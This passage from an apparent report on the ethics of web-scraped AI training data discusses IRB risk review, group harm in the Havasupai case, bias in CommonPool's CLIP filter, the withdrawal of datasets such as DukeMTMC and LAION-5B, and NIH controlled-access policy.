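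### Evidence to require before release

A board reviewing CommonPool would have learned very little from a plan that promised to blur faces and remove explicit material. It would have needed results, and most of them before anyone else could download the data:

1. **A random sample that people have checked.** The board should first decide how many passports or medical records it could tolerate in the full dataset, since this determines the size of the sample. To show that there were no more than 10,000, the curators would have to check 3.84 million items and find none. At a minute each, that would take about 32 work-years, so the board might accept less certainty in return for better targeted searches.
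2. **Targeted searches for rare and serious content**, in all the main languages of the dataset, with the number of planted items that each search found. The board should see what the curators searched for, so that it can suggest what they forgot.
3. **The expected number of failures for each filter.** For face blurring, this means the number of faces left visible in the whole dataset, with a confidence interval, and not just a detection rate.
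4. **A re-identification test.** Volunteers could contribute pictures of themselves, which the curators would process like the rest. An outside team would then try to identify them with current face search tools. This avoids searching for strangers, and the results would go out of date as the tools improved.
5. **A count of near-identical images** at different addresses, and an explanation of any that the curators kept.
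6. **Extraction tests on models trained with the data**, including attempts to recover the planted items. If a developer relies on differential privacy instead, the board needs ε, δ and a statement of whether the guarantee covers a passage, an image or a person.

CommonPool's curators trained hundreds of models before they published the dataset, so they could have run the last of these tests. They could not have tested models that others had not yet built, and a board would have to be cautious about good results from small models, because larger models tend to memorize more.

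None of this requires unusual resources. Hong and five colleagues mostly used existing tools. They did the audit two years after release, when their findings could no longer affect the copies people already had. A board that saw the figure of 109 million faces before release could have told the curators to try a second detector, or to drop every image on which two detectors disagreed. In the audit's sample of 100,000, dropping the images in which only Rekognition found a face would have removed 1,445 images, about 1.4 percent of the sample.

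## Judging risk to individuals, harm to groups and fairness

With those results, a board would know roughly how many passports, résumés and unblurred faces a release would expose. It would still have to decide whether the project was worth the risk. Two of the Common Rule's criteria apply to that decision. The risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits, and the selection of subjects must be equitable.

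### Weighing risk against benefit

A board reduces the risk first and then judges what is left. In the sleep study, it might make the psychologist pay for taxis so that nobody drives home exhausted. It would then ask whether learning more about memory justifies the remaining discomfort. The rule has no formula for this, and two boards could reasonably disagree.

When HHS (1981) rewrote the regulation, it advised boards to consider people's circumstances, since someone under physical or emotional duress may be at greater risk. It dropped a proposal that boards review scientific methods, because peer review already did that. But it still expected boards to insist on a sound design, reasoning that a study should expose no more people to risk than the science requires.

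How closely a board reviews a study depends largely on whether the risk is minimal. The Code of Federal Regulations defines minimal risk as harm whose "probability and magnitude" are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. SACHRP told HHS in 2008 that the definition was meant to identify harm "low enough" to justify a waiver of consent or expedited review, which may involve only one board member. SACHRP thought that once AI research was labeled minimal risk, comparing its risks and benefits would offer little protection.

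### A small risk to a hundred million people

Suppose a curator wants to release pictures of 100 million people, and the release gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. A violent former partner might find someone's address, for example. The chance is similar to that of dying on a car journey of a couple of hours, so a board could reasonably call it minimal. But the expected number of victims is

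100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 people

If the sleep study carried the same risk for each of its 60 volunteers, the psychologist could repeat it more than 16,000 times before she would expect to seriously harm one person. The definition of minimal risk treats the two projects alike because it does not depend on the number of people.

The figure of 100 is an average. If the harms were independent, the total would almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If they had a common cause, such as a face search company adding the whole dataset to its index, there might be no victims or many thousands.

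The per-person standard makes sense for a volunteer deciding whether to join a study, because her own chance of harm does not depend on how many other people join. Almost any risk looks dangerous when multiplied by 100 million, and the benefits may grow with the numbers too. But the people in a scraped dataset are not deciding whether to join, and a board that decides for all of them should compare the total harm with the total benefit. The rule allows this, since it refers to risks to "subjects" in the plural, but nothing about the minimal-risk label would prompt a lone reviewer to multiply the risk to each person by the number of people.

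Some people may also face a much higher risk than the average. The 2025 audit of CommonPool estimated that the dataset contained 168,000 résumés. If all 100 victims were among the people who wrote them, the risk for that group would be one in 1,680, which few boards would call minimal. A board should ask for three figures: the average risk, the risk to the most exposed group, and the expected number of victims. If most of the harm came from the résumés, the curators could remove them and keep nearly all the data. HHS's advice about exposing no more people than necessary would give the board a reason to insist on removing them.

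### The effects a board may not count

Under section 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy, among the risks they compare with benefits. In 1981 HHS said only that boards should consider what might result from the conduct of the research, without explaining why.

The usual explanation is that a board's dislike of a study's political implications should not be grounds for blocking it. For example, an economist might study whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and a board member who feared the resulting policy could call it a risk and vote against the study. Researchers at the time were already worried about the boards' power, and some told HHS that requiring review of research it did not fund would intrude on academic freedom and violate the First Amendment.

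A reviewing body may also have its own interest in the findings. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a case study about environmental toxins, cites the clause when discussing a committee of the Massachusetts health department. If a study found a hazard, the department might have to act, so its committee was not well placed to judge whether the study should go ahead.

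SACHRP objected that the rule counts benefits but not harms to society. A curator building a dataset of medical images can cite future patients to show that the knowledge is important, but a critic can't cite the patients for whom the resulting software will work badly, because the rule excludes long-range effects from the risks a board considers. SACHRP regarded regulated research as a public enterprise in which both social benefits and social harms should count. It expected most boards to read the clause as excluding from review any harm to groups from profiling or reinforced bias. *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a guide for clinical researchers by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, notes that boards might interpret the clause differently.

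In *International scope of biomedical research ethics review*, Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) asked legal and ethics scholars how they interpret the rules for biomedical research in 22 countries. Eight countries, including Canada, China and the United Kingdom, require ethics committees to consider effects on society. Another 13 permit it, mostly because their rules do not mention the subject. Only the United States prohibits it, and it is also the only one to prohibit considering effects beyond the research period. Other scholars in the same country might interpret the rules differently, but the findings make it hard to argue that research would be impossible if committees could consider effects on society.

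The clause could be narrower and still prevent boards from vetoing research for political reasons. It could stop boards from counting laws that a legislature might pass in response to a finding as risks, but let them count injuries from a product that the researchers intend to build. Passing a law requires a public decision that citizens can contest, while a product may injure people before anyone has debated it.

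### Whether a leak is a long-range effect

The clause is a poor defence for a curator whose dataset leaks personal information, even if the curator argues that whatever strangers do with the dataset after its release is a long-range effect. The clause concerns the application of knowledge. A thief who copies a passport number from CommonPool is not applying anything the curators learned about filtering, and the number would be just as exposed if they had learned nothing.

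SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) supports this reading. It separates harms caused directly by a study, or by how researchers publish it, from harms that depend on a chain of later events. Its examples of direct harm include loss of privacy, stigma and legal risk. A report on a cluster of teenage suicides, for instance, might identify the families, and a board should prevent that. If an insurer later refused to cover a family, SACHRP would consider the harm too remote.

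A board cannot ignore a risk merely because it involves another person's choice, since researchers keep records confidential because of what other people might do with them. The curator could reply that a leaked passport does no harm until somebody misuses it, but the suicide report also does no harm until a reader recognises the family.

The argument is less clear-cut for models. If the curators train a test model that has memorized a résumé and release it with the data, the leak is as direct as in the passport example. If another company's model reproduces the résumé, the leak is less direct but still foreseeable, because the curators released the data for training. The harm from a hiring tool that turns down members of a minority is much less direct. It depends on a developer and an employer, and the applicants may not be in the dataset.

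A lawyer might point out that the clause doesn't strictly apply, because the hiring tool uses the data and not the curators' findings. The board would then be allowed to consider the tool's effects but not required to, because the criterion for approval covers only risks to subjects. SACHRP wanted boards to protect other people as well, but only from direct harms that exceed minimal risk.

| Harm | Who suffers it | Would a board count it? |
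|---|---|---|
| A stranger copies a passport from the released dataset | The passport's owner | Yes |
| The curators' own released model reproduces a résumé | The person who wrote it | Yes |
| Another company's model reproduces the résumé | The person who wrote it | Probably |
| A published finding stigmatises a named group | Its members, in the data or not | It should on SACHRP's test if the risk is more than minimal, but many boards would not |
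| A hiring tool trained on the data turns down a minority's applications | The applicants | Probably not |
| A legislature cites the findings to expand surveillance | The public | No |

### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known American dispute over harm to a group involved the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people whose home is in the Grand Canyon. *Genetic Research among the Havasupai* (Sterling, 2011) recounts that it began in 1989, when members asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University whom they trusted, why diabetes was becoming more common among them. Martin brought in Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He reportedly told her that he doubted the tribe would be interested.

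The tribal council authorised a study of genetic links to diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. The researchers took blood from about 100 members the following month. The donors believed the research was about diabetes, but the form they signed said the samples would be used to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which covered far more than the council had authorised. Most had not finished high school, and English was a second language for many.

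The researchers did not find the genetic link they were looking for and gave up the diabetes work in 1991 without telling the tribe their conclusions, but they kept collecting blood until 1994. *Informed consent process at center of another suit* reports the tribe's count of nearly 400 samples from more than 180 people. Researchers at the university used the samples to study schizophrenia, and published papers on inbreeding, alcoholism and the tribe's migration from Asia.

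The tribe learned about the other studies by chance in 2003, when one of its members, Carletta Tilousi, attended a dissertation presentation at the university (*Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*). The tribe and its members sued for a total of $75 million. A trial court ruled against them because they had not met Arizona's requirements for notifying public bodies of a claim, but the Arizona Court of Appeals revived the case in 2008 (*Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents*).

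The university settled in April 2010. It paid $700,000 to 41 tribe members, returned the blood, and promised scholarships and help getting federal money for a clinic. It had reportedly spent $1.7 million on its defence. Some of the donors had died by then, and Tilousi told The Independent, in *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, that the tribe would take their blood back to the canyon so that their spirits could rest.

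Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the donors had consented to the later studies. Markow said she had been "doing good science". Her lawyer told ICT, in *Havasupai blood case lives on*, that she had followed the guidelines of the time and that every donor had signed a very broadly worded form. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* agrees that the wording would permit the additional studies. Sterling nevertheless considers the studies a violation of informed consent because nobody had made the researchers' full aims clear to the donors, an objection that could hold even if the form was broad enough.

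### Harm to people who gave no blood

The migration studies affected the whole tribe. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the law professor Hank Greely explains that the Havasupai knew they had been created in the canyon and had always lived there. Research tracing their ancestors to Asia contradicted this for every member, including those who had never given blood. Inbreeding and schizophrenia were also highly taboo in Havasupai culture, according to Arizona State University's own Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

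This is group harm, which falls on people because they belong to a group, whether or not researchers used their data. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented it, because the papers were about the Havasupai. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* warns that stigma can follow when researchers remove individual names from samples but keep the name of the group. Drabiak-Syed (2016), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, argues that researchers should treat group, cultural and dignitary harms as legitimate risks. A dignitary harm is an affront to someone's dignity, which can occur without financial loss or injury.

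A training dataset can harm a group in a similar way. Suppose most of the captions that mention a small religious community come from websites hostile to it. A model could learn to associate the community with violence, and its members would suffer even if none of them appeared in any picture.

Counting group harm has a drawback. Sterling allows that the data in the Havasupai papers may have been accurate, and a group that could veto any unwelcome finding could stop historians and geneticists from publishing the truth. A similar fear lies behind the long-range effects clause. But the researchers could have avoided most of the trouble by asking the Havasupai for permission before each new study, without giving them control over the findings. Some members might have agreed.

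### Who can speak for a group

The Havasupai have a government, so the researchers had someone to ask for permission. The Code of Federal Regulations leaves in force any tribal law that gives research subjects additional protection, and it allows a joint project to have more than one IRB if tribal law requires it. A tribe can therefore require its own review, and a researcher may need the tribe's permission as well as each donor's consent.

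Few of the groups in a web dataset have a representative body that could authorise the use of their data. People with epilepsy have charities, but most never chose one to represent them. Gay teenagers and women over 60 have no council that could authorise the use of their pictures. Some groups exist only because a model has sorted people together, such as customers whose shopping habits resemble those of people who default on loans. Members of these groups can't appoint a representative because they don't know they have been grouped.

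Even an established leader may not speak for everyone. A religious leader might ask a curator to remove interviews with people who had left the faith, even if those people wanted to stay in the dataset. A tribe's authority is also harder to exercise on the web than in a clinic. Its council could refuse to let researchers take blood on its land, but a scraper can collect photographs of tribe members from a newspaper's website without anyone in the tribe knowing.

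SACHRP accepted that no arrangement would satisfy everybody but did not think this excused doing nothing. It asked the health secretary to consider setting up forums where affected groups could be heard. It also wanted guidance to ensure that HHS considered the benefits and risks to such groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. A funder can act earlier than a board and is not bound by the long-range effects clause, which applies only to IRBs. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review also works at the funding stage.

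Without such forums, a board could still require the kind of consultation that precedes emergency trials, with several organisations from each group the dataset is most likely to affect.

### Whose pictures the filter keeps

The *Belmont Report*'s principle of justice was mainly meant to stop researchers from relying too heavily on people who were easy to reach. HHS therefore said in 1981 that researchers should justify studying people in hospitals and other institutions, or disproportionate numbers of poor people or ethnic minorities. Leaving people out of training data can also disadvantage them, because models tend to be less accurate for groups with few examples.

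Much of this selection happens after scraping. To make their best training set, CommonPool's curators used a filter based on OpenAI's original CLIP model. The filter turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and scores the pair by how closely the two lists agree. The curators kept the top-scoring 30 percent. Rachel Hong, who also led the later privacy audit, examined this filter with Kohno and colleagues in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). They applied it to the smallest version of CommonPool, which reduced 12.8 million pairs to 3.84 million, and compared the remaining pairs with the original set.

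Captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" failed the CLIP filter much more often than captions with other identity terms. Researchers had already found the same pattern in filters meant to remove offensive text, but CLIP was not trained for that purpose.

For the images, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's Rekognition on a random 100,000 and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it detected exactly one face. Rekognition labelled 42 percent more faces male than female before filtering, and 64 percent more afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented. Pictures of girls and very young women passed the filter more often than pictures of boys and young men, but pictures of older women passed at a low rate.

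Language had a larger effect. About 36 percent of captions were in English, and 48 percent of these passed, compared with 30 percent of all pairs. English would therefore make up roughly 57 percent of the filtered data. Some of this gap is expected, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Pairs from non-Western websites also tended to pass less often.

The results for race were mixed. The researchers grouped faces by their similarity, in CLIP's representation, to photographs of people who had stated their race. The filter removed the largest share of the Asian group, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups. It therefore did not favour the largest group here, although White faces, about two-thirds of the total before filtering, remained a majority afterwards.

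All these labels came from keywords or software, which make mistakes and don't capture how people describe themselves. The study also doesn't prove that CLIP filtering removed pictures because of who was in them. Pictures of some groups may come from websites with worse captions, and even a fair filter would remove more of those. Either way, the effect on the training data is the same.

A board that took equitable selection seriously could ask curators to report how much of each group's data their filter removes. The researchers published their code, so this would take little work. The board should also ask what happens to the rejected pictures. CommonPool is the collection before this filter is applied, so rejected pictures remain in the public table, where anyone can find them. An older woman in Vietnam could face the same risk to her privacy as everyone else while models learned less about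 people like her. The Belmont Report described a similar injustice, in which poor ward patients bore most of the burdens of research while private patients received most of the benefits.

### More faces without asking

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was wrong for about 35 percent of darker-skinned women and 0.3 percent of lighter-skinned men. The obvious remedy is to collect more pictures of underrepresented people, and IBM tried it. In January 2019 the company released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million face images with measurements such as skin colour, facial proportions and estimated age. IBM wanted the set to help researchers make face recognition fairer and more accurate.

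IBM had taken the pictures from a large collection of Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences. Two months later NBC News reported that the people in them had not agreed to this, and that some of the photographers were surprised to learn of it. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but it had not published a list people could use to check whether they were included. Residents of Illinois, which requires consent to collect certain biometric data, later sued.

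Both criticisms of IBM were justified. Its software worked badly for darker-skinned women, and its attempt to fix this used people's faces without asking them. People from the groups that face recognition worked badly for would also have had reason to worry about how the police might use a more accurate version. Greater accuracy reduces false matches, but it also makes surveillance more effective. Whether someone benefits from being in the dataset depends on who will use the software and for what.

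A board can question whether fairness requires more scraping. Developers can use pictures of people who have consented, such as those in FHIBE, to test whether a system works equally well for different groups. Training needs far more pictures, but the filter study suggests that some could come from the 70 percent of pairs the filter discards. Curators could adjust the filter to keep more pairs from the groups it treats worst before collecting anyone else's picture. That would improve representation without exposing more people, although the people already in the collection still wouldn't have consented.

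Keeping people in the data is not always in their interest either. The filter's low pass rate for captions about gay and transgender people leaves models with less information about them, but some of those captions name private individuals. A board should prefer pictures of people who chose to be public about being gay or transgender, even if this leaves these groups with a smaller share of the data.

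### Who benefits from public data

The *Belmont Report* also says that when public money pays for research, the resulting treatments should not go only to people who can afford them, and the research should not unduly involve groups who are unlikely to benefit from its later applications. Both points were written for medicine, but they also apply to CommonPool, which had federal grants and which companies may use commercially.

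The public arguably does benefit. People who appear in web datasets also use search engines, translation and image generators, often for free. An open dataset lets universities and small companies study models that only a few large firms could otherwise afford to build. Hong and colleagues could measure the filter's effects only because the curators had published the data it worked on.

Everyone shares these benefits, but some people bear much more of the burden than others. When the researchers sorted websites by type, stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to each other, also had a very high pass rate. The filter therefore favours pictures that people make for a living. If an image generator can produce a similar photograph or worksheet, the photographer or teacher may lose a sale to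 a product that their own work helped to build. Lee and colleagues note that visual artists have raised the same fear and also worry about damage to their reputations.

The person whose passport is in the dataset has a different complaint. She gets the same free image generator as her neighbour, who isn't in the dataset, but only she has to worry about identity theft. Paying everyone in the data a small fee would not help her much, even if the curators could find them. Removing the passport would help her more.

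The Havasupai settlement dealt with benefits more directly than most. Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) reports that, besides money, it included an agreement to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development. The tribe had asked for help with diabetes in 1989, but was promised help with a clinic only after a lawsuit. A funder could ask for something comparable at the start of a dataset project, such as models that work in the languages of the people whose pages the curators scrape, or free access for the schools and patient groups whose material they use. The Common Rule does not require a board to ask for any of this. Its criterion of equitable selection covers who takes part in the research but not who profits afterwards.

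## Controlling, correcting and withdrawing a dataset after release

A board can monitor a study after approving it and stop it if necessary. These powers ought to matter even more for a dataset than for an experiment, because most misuse of a dataset happens after release. But they work only while the researchers still control the data.

The DukeMTMC dataset did go through IRB review. One day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University used eight cameras to film students walking between classes. They compiled more than 2 million frames showing about 2,000 people to test software that follows people from one camera to the next. The Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the work. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), the IRB had approved filming in a defined indoor space and sharing the data only with researchers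 who asked. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

The board investigated only after press reports in 2019, and Duke took the website down that April. Researchers around the world had been downloading the data since 2016. Hikvision and SenseTime, which have supplied Chinese police with face recognition software, had tested their methods on DukeMTMC or datasets derived from it. Two Chinese military academies had also used it. One of the Duke researchers said that posters had warned people about the filming and that nobody had asked to be left out. His supervisor, Carlo Tomasi, apologised. A Duke vice president said of the downloaded data, "We have no way of knowing how it was used".

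The board's conditions would have prevented most of this if the researchers had followed them. By the time the board learned they hadn't, closing the website could not retrieve the copies already made.

### What each of the board's powers depends on

| Power after approval | Who must have the data for it to work | After a public release |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | The researchers, who report to the board | Curators can report only on their own copy and their own work |
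| Approval of changes | The researchers, who need permission for a new procedure | Other people choose new uses without asking the board |
| Reports of unexpected problems | Someone who would notice harm to the subjects | An outsider may find the problem, and has no duty to tell the board |
| Suspension | Someone the board can order to stop | People can go on using the copies they have |
| A subject's right to leave | Someone who can find that person's records | The person may not know about the dataset |

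Yearly review might not happen. The Code of Federal Regulations does not normally require it for research that qualifies for expedited review, and SACHRP expected boards to put most AI projects that needed review in that group. A board can still require yearly review if it records its reasons. The board must also have a procedure for deciding which projects need someone other than the researchers to verify that nothing important has changed. A verifier who looked at DukeMTMC's website would have seen that the data were public.

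The duty to report unexpected problems covers risks to "subjects or others", so it could include people who are not in the dataset. But curators have no contact with the people in scraped data and often learn about a problem from a journalist, whereas the psychologist running the sleep study would see a volunteer faint or hear from him the next day.

Under the US human-subjects rule, a volunteer in a sleep-deprivation study can go home after ten hours awake without penalty, but the psychologist doesn't have to delete the test results she already has. People in a scraped dataset aren't taking part in anything they could stop, so they could withdraw only by having their data deleted, which the rule doesn't promise even to volunteers.

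If a university seriously fails to comply, the funding agency can also suspend or end its support. This threat is strong during a grant but weakens once the researchers have spent the money and published the data.

### How LAION cleaned its dataset

LAION-5B, the dataset whose methods CommonPool's curators followed, was a table of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known illegal pictures, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find more candidates. They did not view the images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child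 Abuse*. They reported the matches to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed them where possible. The researchers identified 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary and said, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European law required such material to be deleted immediately. It urged anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION later complained that it had first heard about the findings from Bloomberg, a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months.

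The cleaning took more than eight months. LAION already had fingerprints of the images, computed in early 2023 to guard against people swapping the picture at a web address. It compared these with about 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child protection organisations and another 3,114 from Thiel, so its staff never had to open a link. LAION (2024) reports finding and removing 2,236 matches, including Stanford's 1,008. Many of these links were probably dead, so LAION regards the figure as an upper limit, but it does not cover material that these organisations did not already know about. LAION also removed links matching a list of 399 from Human Rights Watch, some of which led to private information about children.

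On 30 August 2024 LAION released two cleaned versions of LAION-5B under the name Re-LAION-5B. Users must now give their affiliation and agree to conditions before downloading either version. Anyone with the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the links that are missing. The comparison does not reveal which links pointed to abuse material, because LAION also removed tens of millions of others.

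Curators who had to remove passports or résumés could use the same method. A plain list of the deleted rows would show thieves where to find the most sensitive ones. But LAION could only urge people to clean their copies. They have some reason to do so, since *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that simply downloading certain datasets can create legal liability. Cleaning the dataset also did not change models that developers had already trained on the old version, including Stable Diffusion.

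### Permanent withdrawal

MIT permanently withdrew Tiny Images in the summer of 2020, after The Register, a technology news site, told the university about Prabhu and Birhane's findings. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reproduces the apology from the dataset's creators, who explained that the images, only 32 pixels square, were often too small for people to recognise. They said that checking all 80 million by hand, even if feasible, therefore could not guarantee finding every offensive one. They asked everyone to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a popular test set made from some of the same images with new labels, remained available.

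*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined what researchers do after a dataset is withdrawn. It analysed 946 papers that cited one of three face or pedestrian datasets, or a derivative of one. Labeled Faces in the Wild was still in circulation. The creators of the other two, DukeMTMC and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, had taken them down in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M had more than 10 million images of roughly 100,000 people. For each withdrawn dataset, Peng and colleagues read about a fifth of the papers.

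| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers read | 276 | 275 |
| Papers read that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Is the original still available? | Yes, on two other sites | The researchers found no copy |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | None found |

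If the samples were representative, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times, though some of that work had probably started before the withdrawal. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post about an earlier stage of their project, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 papers published after the withdrawal that used DukeMTMC's data, many of them from leading conferences.

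People kept using the datasets partly because the creators never clearly told them to stop. Microsoft said it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". Tomasi apologised in a letter to the student newspaper, but Peng and colleagues found no such explanation in any official channel. When Microsoft took down the dataset's website, it also removed the licence, which banned passing the data on. Someone who found a copy elsewhere would have had no easy way to learn about the withdrawal or the ban.

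Derivatives also kept the data in use. One team had automatically cropped DukeMTMC's frames to make a test for recognising the same person in different pictures, and this version became much more popular than the original. The researchers examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including families of trained models, and seven had new labels, such as gender, race or "attractiveness". MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it used licences that permit commercial use.

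These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers could not find every derivative and looked mainly at published research. They also don't show how many more people would have used the data if the creators had left the datasets online. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) counted the projects again and reports four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. The difference may not reflect a decline in use, because the four came from a Google search for the dataset's name, which would miss any project that used the data under another name.

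Prabhu and Birhane, whose work led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images, have argued that withdrawing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards. They made this argument in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit with Emmanuel Kahembwe of LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. They wrote that withdrawal does little about the underlying problems and that researchers rarely get to see datasets of this size. They preferred a licence that restricted use outside research. They have a point about access, since nobody outside Google could have audited JFT-300M as others audited CommonPool. But what happened to MS-Celeb-1M's licence suggests that a stricter licence would not restrict use much by itself. A curator could instead end public downloads and keep a copy that auditors can apply to see.

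### CommonPool two years later

A dataset of links loses images over time even if nobody withdraws it. When Hong and colleagues tried to download the smallest version of CommonPool in April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links failed. The curators had downloaded all of those images about two years earlier, so the losses averaged around 11 percent a year. At that rate, half the images would be gone after about six years.

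This lets website owners remove images from future downloads without asking the curators, which the students in DukeMTMC could not do. If the company that posted the graduation photograph deletes it, nobody who downloads CommonPool afterwards will get the picture, but earlier downloads will still include it. Links also fail for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as a shop going out of business, so the most sensitive pictures may be the last to disappear.

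The captions stay in the dataset after a website removes an image. If a website took down the picture the audit found of the unconscious child, CommonPool would still contain the child's name and medical condition, because the caption is in its table.

Some pictures are still online but no longer public. The audit estimates that 50 million samples came from a site that now requires a login, and that figure covers only one site. A board might reasonably treat such a change as a reason to review the dataset again. It could tell the curators to test the links every year and delete the row, including the caption, for any picture that is gone or now needs a login. Testing every link would send billions of requests to other people's servers, so the curators might start with the sites where the audit found the most personal information.

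CommonPool is released as a table of links, so two people who download it a year apart already receive different pictures. Researchers would object that they need the same data to repeat an experiment. The curators could keep one complete copy and require anyone who needs to check an earlier result to apply for it.

### Drafts that authors cannot take back

The preprint server arXiv has almost the opposite problem, because a single host could delete a file and the people affected uploaded the files themselves. About 90 percent of its more than 3 million submissions include the source files from which the paper is typeset, and arXiv publishes these too. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable*, report that many authors are surprised that their source files are public. The files may still contain deleted paragraphs, private comments, or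 even passwords. In a study of 600,000 submissions, Apruzzese and Fass found that 27 percent of the uploaded data was not needed to produce the papers.

Authors can post a corrected version of an arXiv paper, but the old one normally stays online. They have granted arXiv a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" licence, and its privacy policy makes them responsible for removing, before they upload, anything they don't want to publish. Keeping old versions lets readers check what a paper originally claimed. Even if arXiv changed its policy, other people would still have the files, because it offers the whole collection for bulk download.

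Pennekamp and colleagues advise researchers who find sensitive information to avoid drawing more attention to it, and to consider how harmful it is and whether anyone can act on a warning. Warnings can also be useful for web datasets. Someone who learns that their password has leaked can change it, and a bank can replace a credit card, even if every copy of the dataset remains in circulation. A warning would do much less for someone whose face or illness is in the data. A board might therefore ask curators to warn people where a warning would help, and save its strictest conditions on release for information that people cannot change.

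### Controlled access

Curators keep more control if they decide who gets a copy. Many people call a dataset "gated" even when users only have to register and accept terms, as with Re-LAION-5B. Registration gives the curators a list of names to contact about a recall, but nobody checks whether the names are real or what the users plan to do with the data.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has a stricter system for genetic data. A researcher describes a project and requests specific datasets. A data access committee checks whether the project fits what the people in the data agreed to. The researcher's institution then signs a data use agreement, which forbids passing the data on or trying to identify anyone. The institution therefore has something to lose if the researcher breaks the agreement, unlike someone who downloads CommonPool anonymously.

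In December, NIH (2025) proposed to extend controlled access to many other kinds of human data from the research it supports. The draft lists health and financial records, images of the face or head, locations precise to within 1,000 metres, and combinations of identifiers such as a name with a passport number. Researchers could share these openly only if the people concerned had explicitly consented to it and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. NIH took comments until 18 March 2026.

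The draft would also require repositories that hold the data, at a minimum, to review each request before granting it, verify who is asking, restrict sharing with certain countries, and meet a recognised security standard. Registration alone would not count as controlled access, so Re-LAION-5B's arrangement would not qualify. For types of data not on the list, researchers would have to consider whether the information could stigmatise people or harm groups, which the Common Rule does not clearly require of an IRB.

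CommonPool contains several types of data on NIH's list, but the draft policy would not cover it because it has no NIH funding. Even for NIH's own projects, the draft calls only for an assessment of the risk, not for controls, when researchers have already shared the data. That concession is realistic, and it is a good reason to settle questions of access before release.

**Workload.** The DataComp datasets were downloaded 2.2 million times. A committee that spent ten minutes on a request for each download would need about 180 work-years. Many downloads were probably repeats or automatic, and having to apply would deter casual users, so the number of requests would be far lower. Curators have managed manual review on a smaller scale. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) found manual review in 20 of 238 papers presenting datasets at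 a leading machine learning conference, some of which involved health records, deepfakes or satellite images.

**Compliance.** An agreement does not guarantee that researchers will follow it. The US Government Accountability Office has recommended that NIH actively monitor whether researchers follow its rules on genomic data, which suggests that NIH's monitoring had not been thorough. The DukeMTMC researchers had also agreed to share their data only on request.

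A committee may trust a famous university more than a freelance journalist. Curators also have an interest in turning away critics, so someone else should decide on requests from auditors.

Curators can avoid some of these problems by never handing over the data. NIH already lets researchers use a few servers that fill gaps in genetic data by comparing the data with a reference collection. A researcher uploads incomplete data and receives the results, but never the reference collection. The server deletes the upload after seven days. A curator could run developers' training programs in the same way and return only the finished model.

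However, the model may have memorized some of the data. NIH addressed this problem in a March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. The notice treats generative models trained on controlled data as derivatives of those data, so researchers may not share the models freely or keep them when their project closes. Applying that rule to web data would prevent the public release of most models, so few curators would accept it for a whole dataset. They might accept it for a small part, such as medical images.

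### Keeping track of copies

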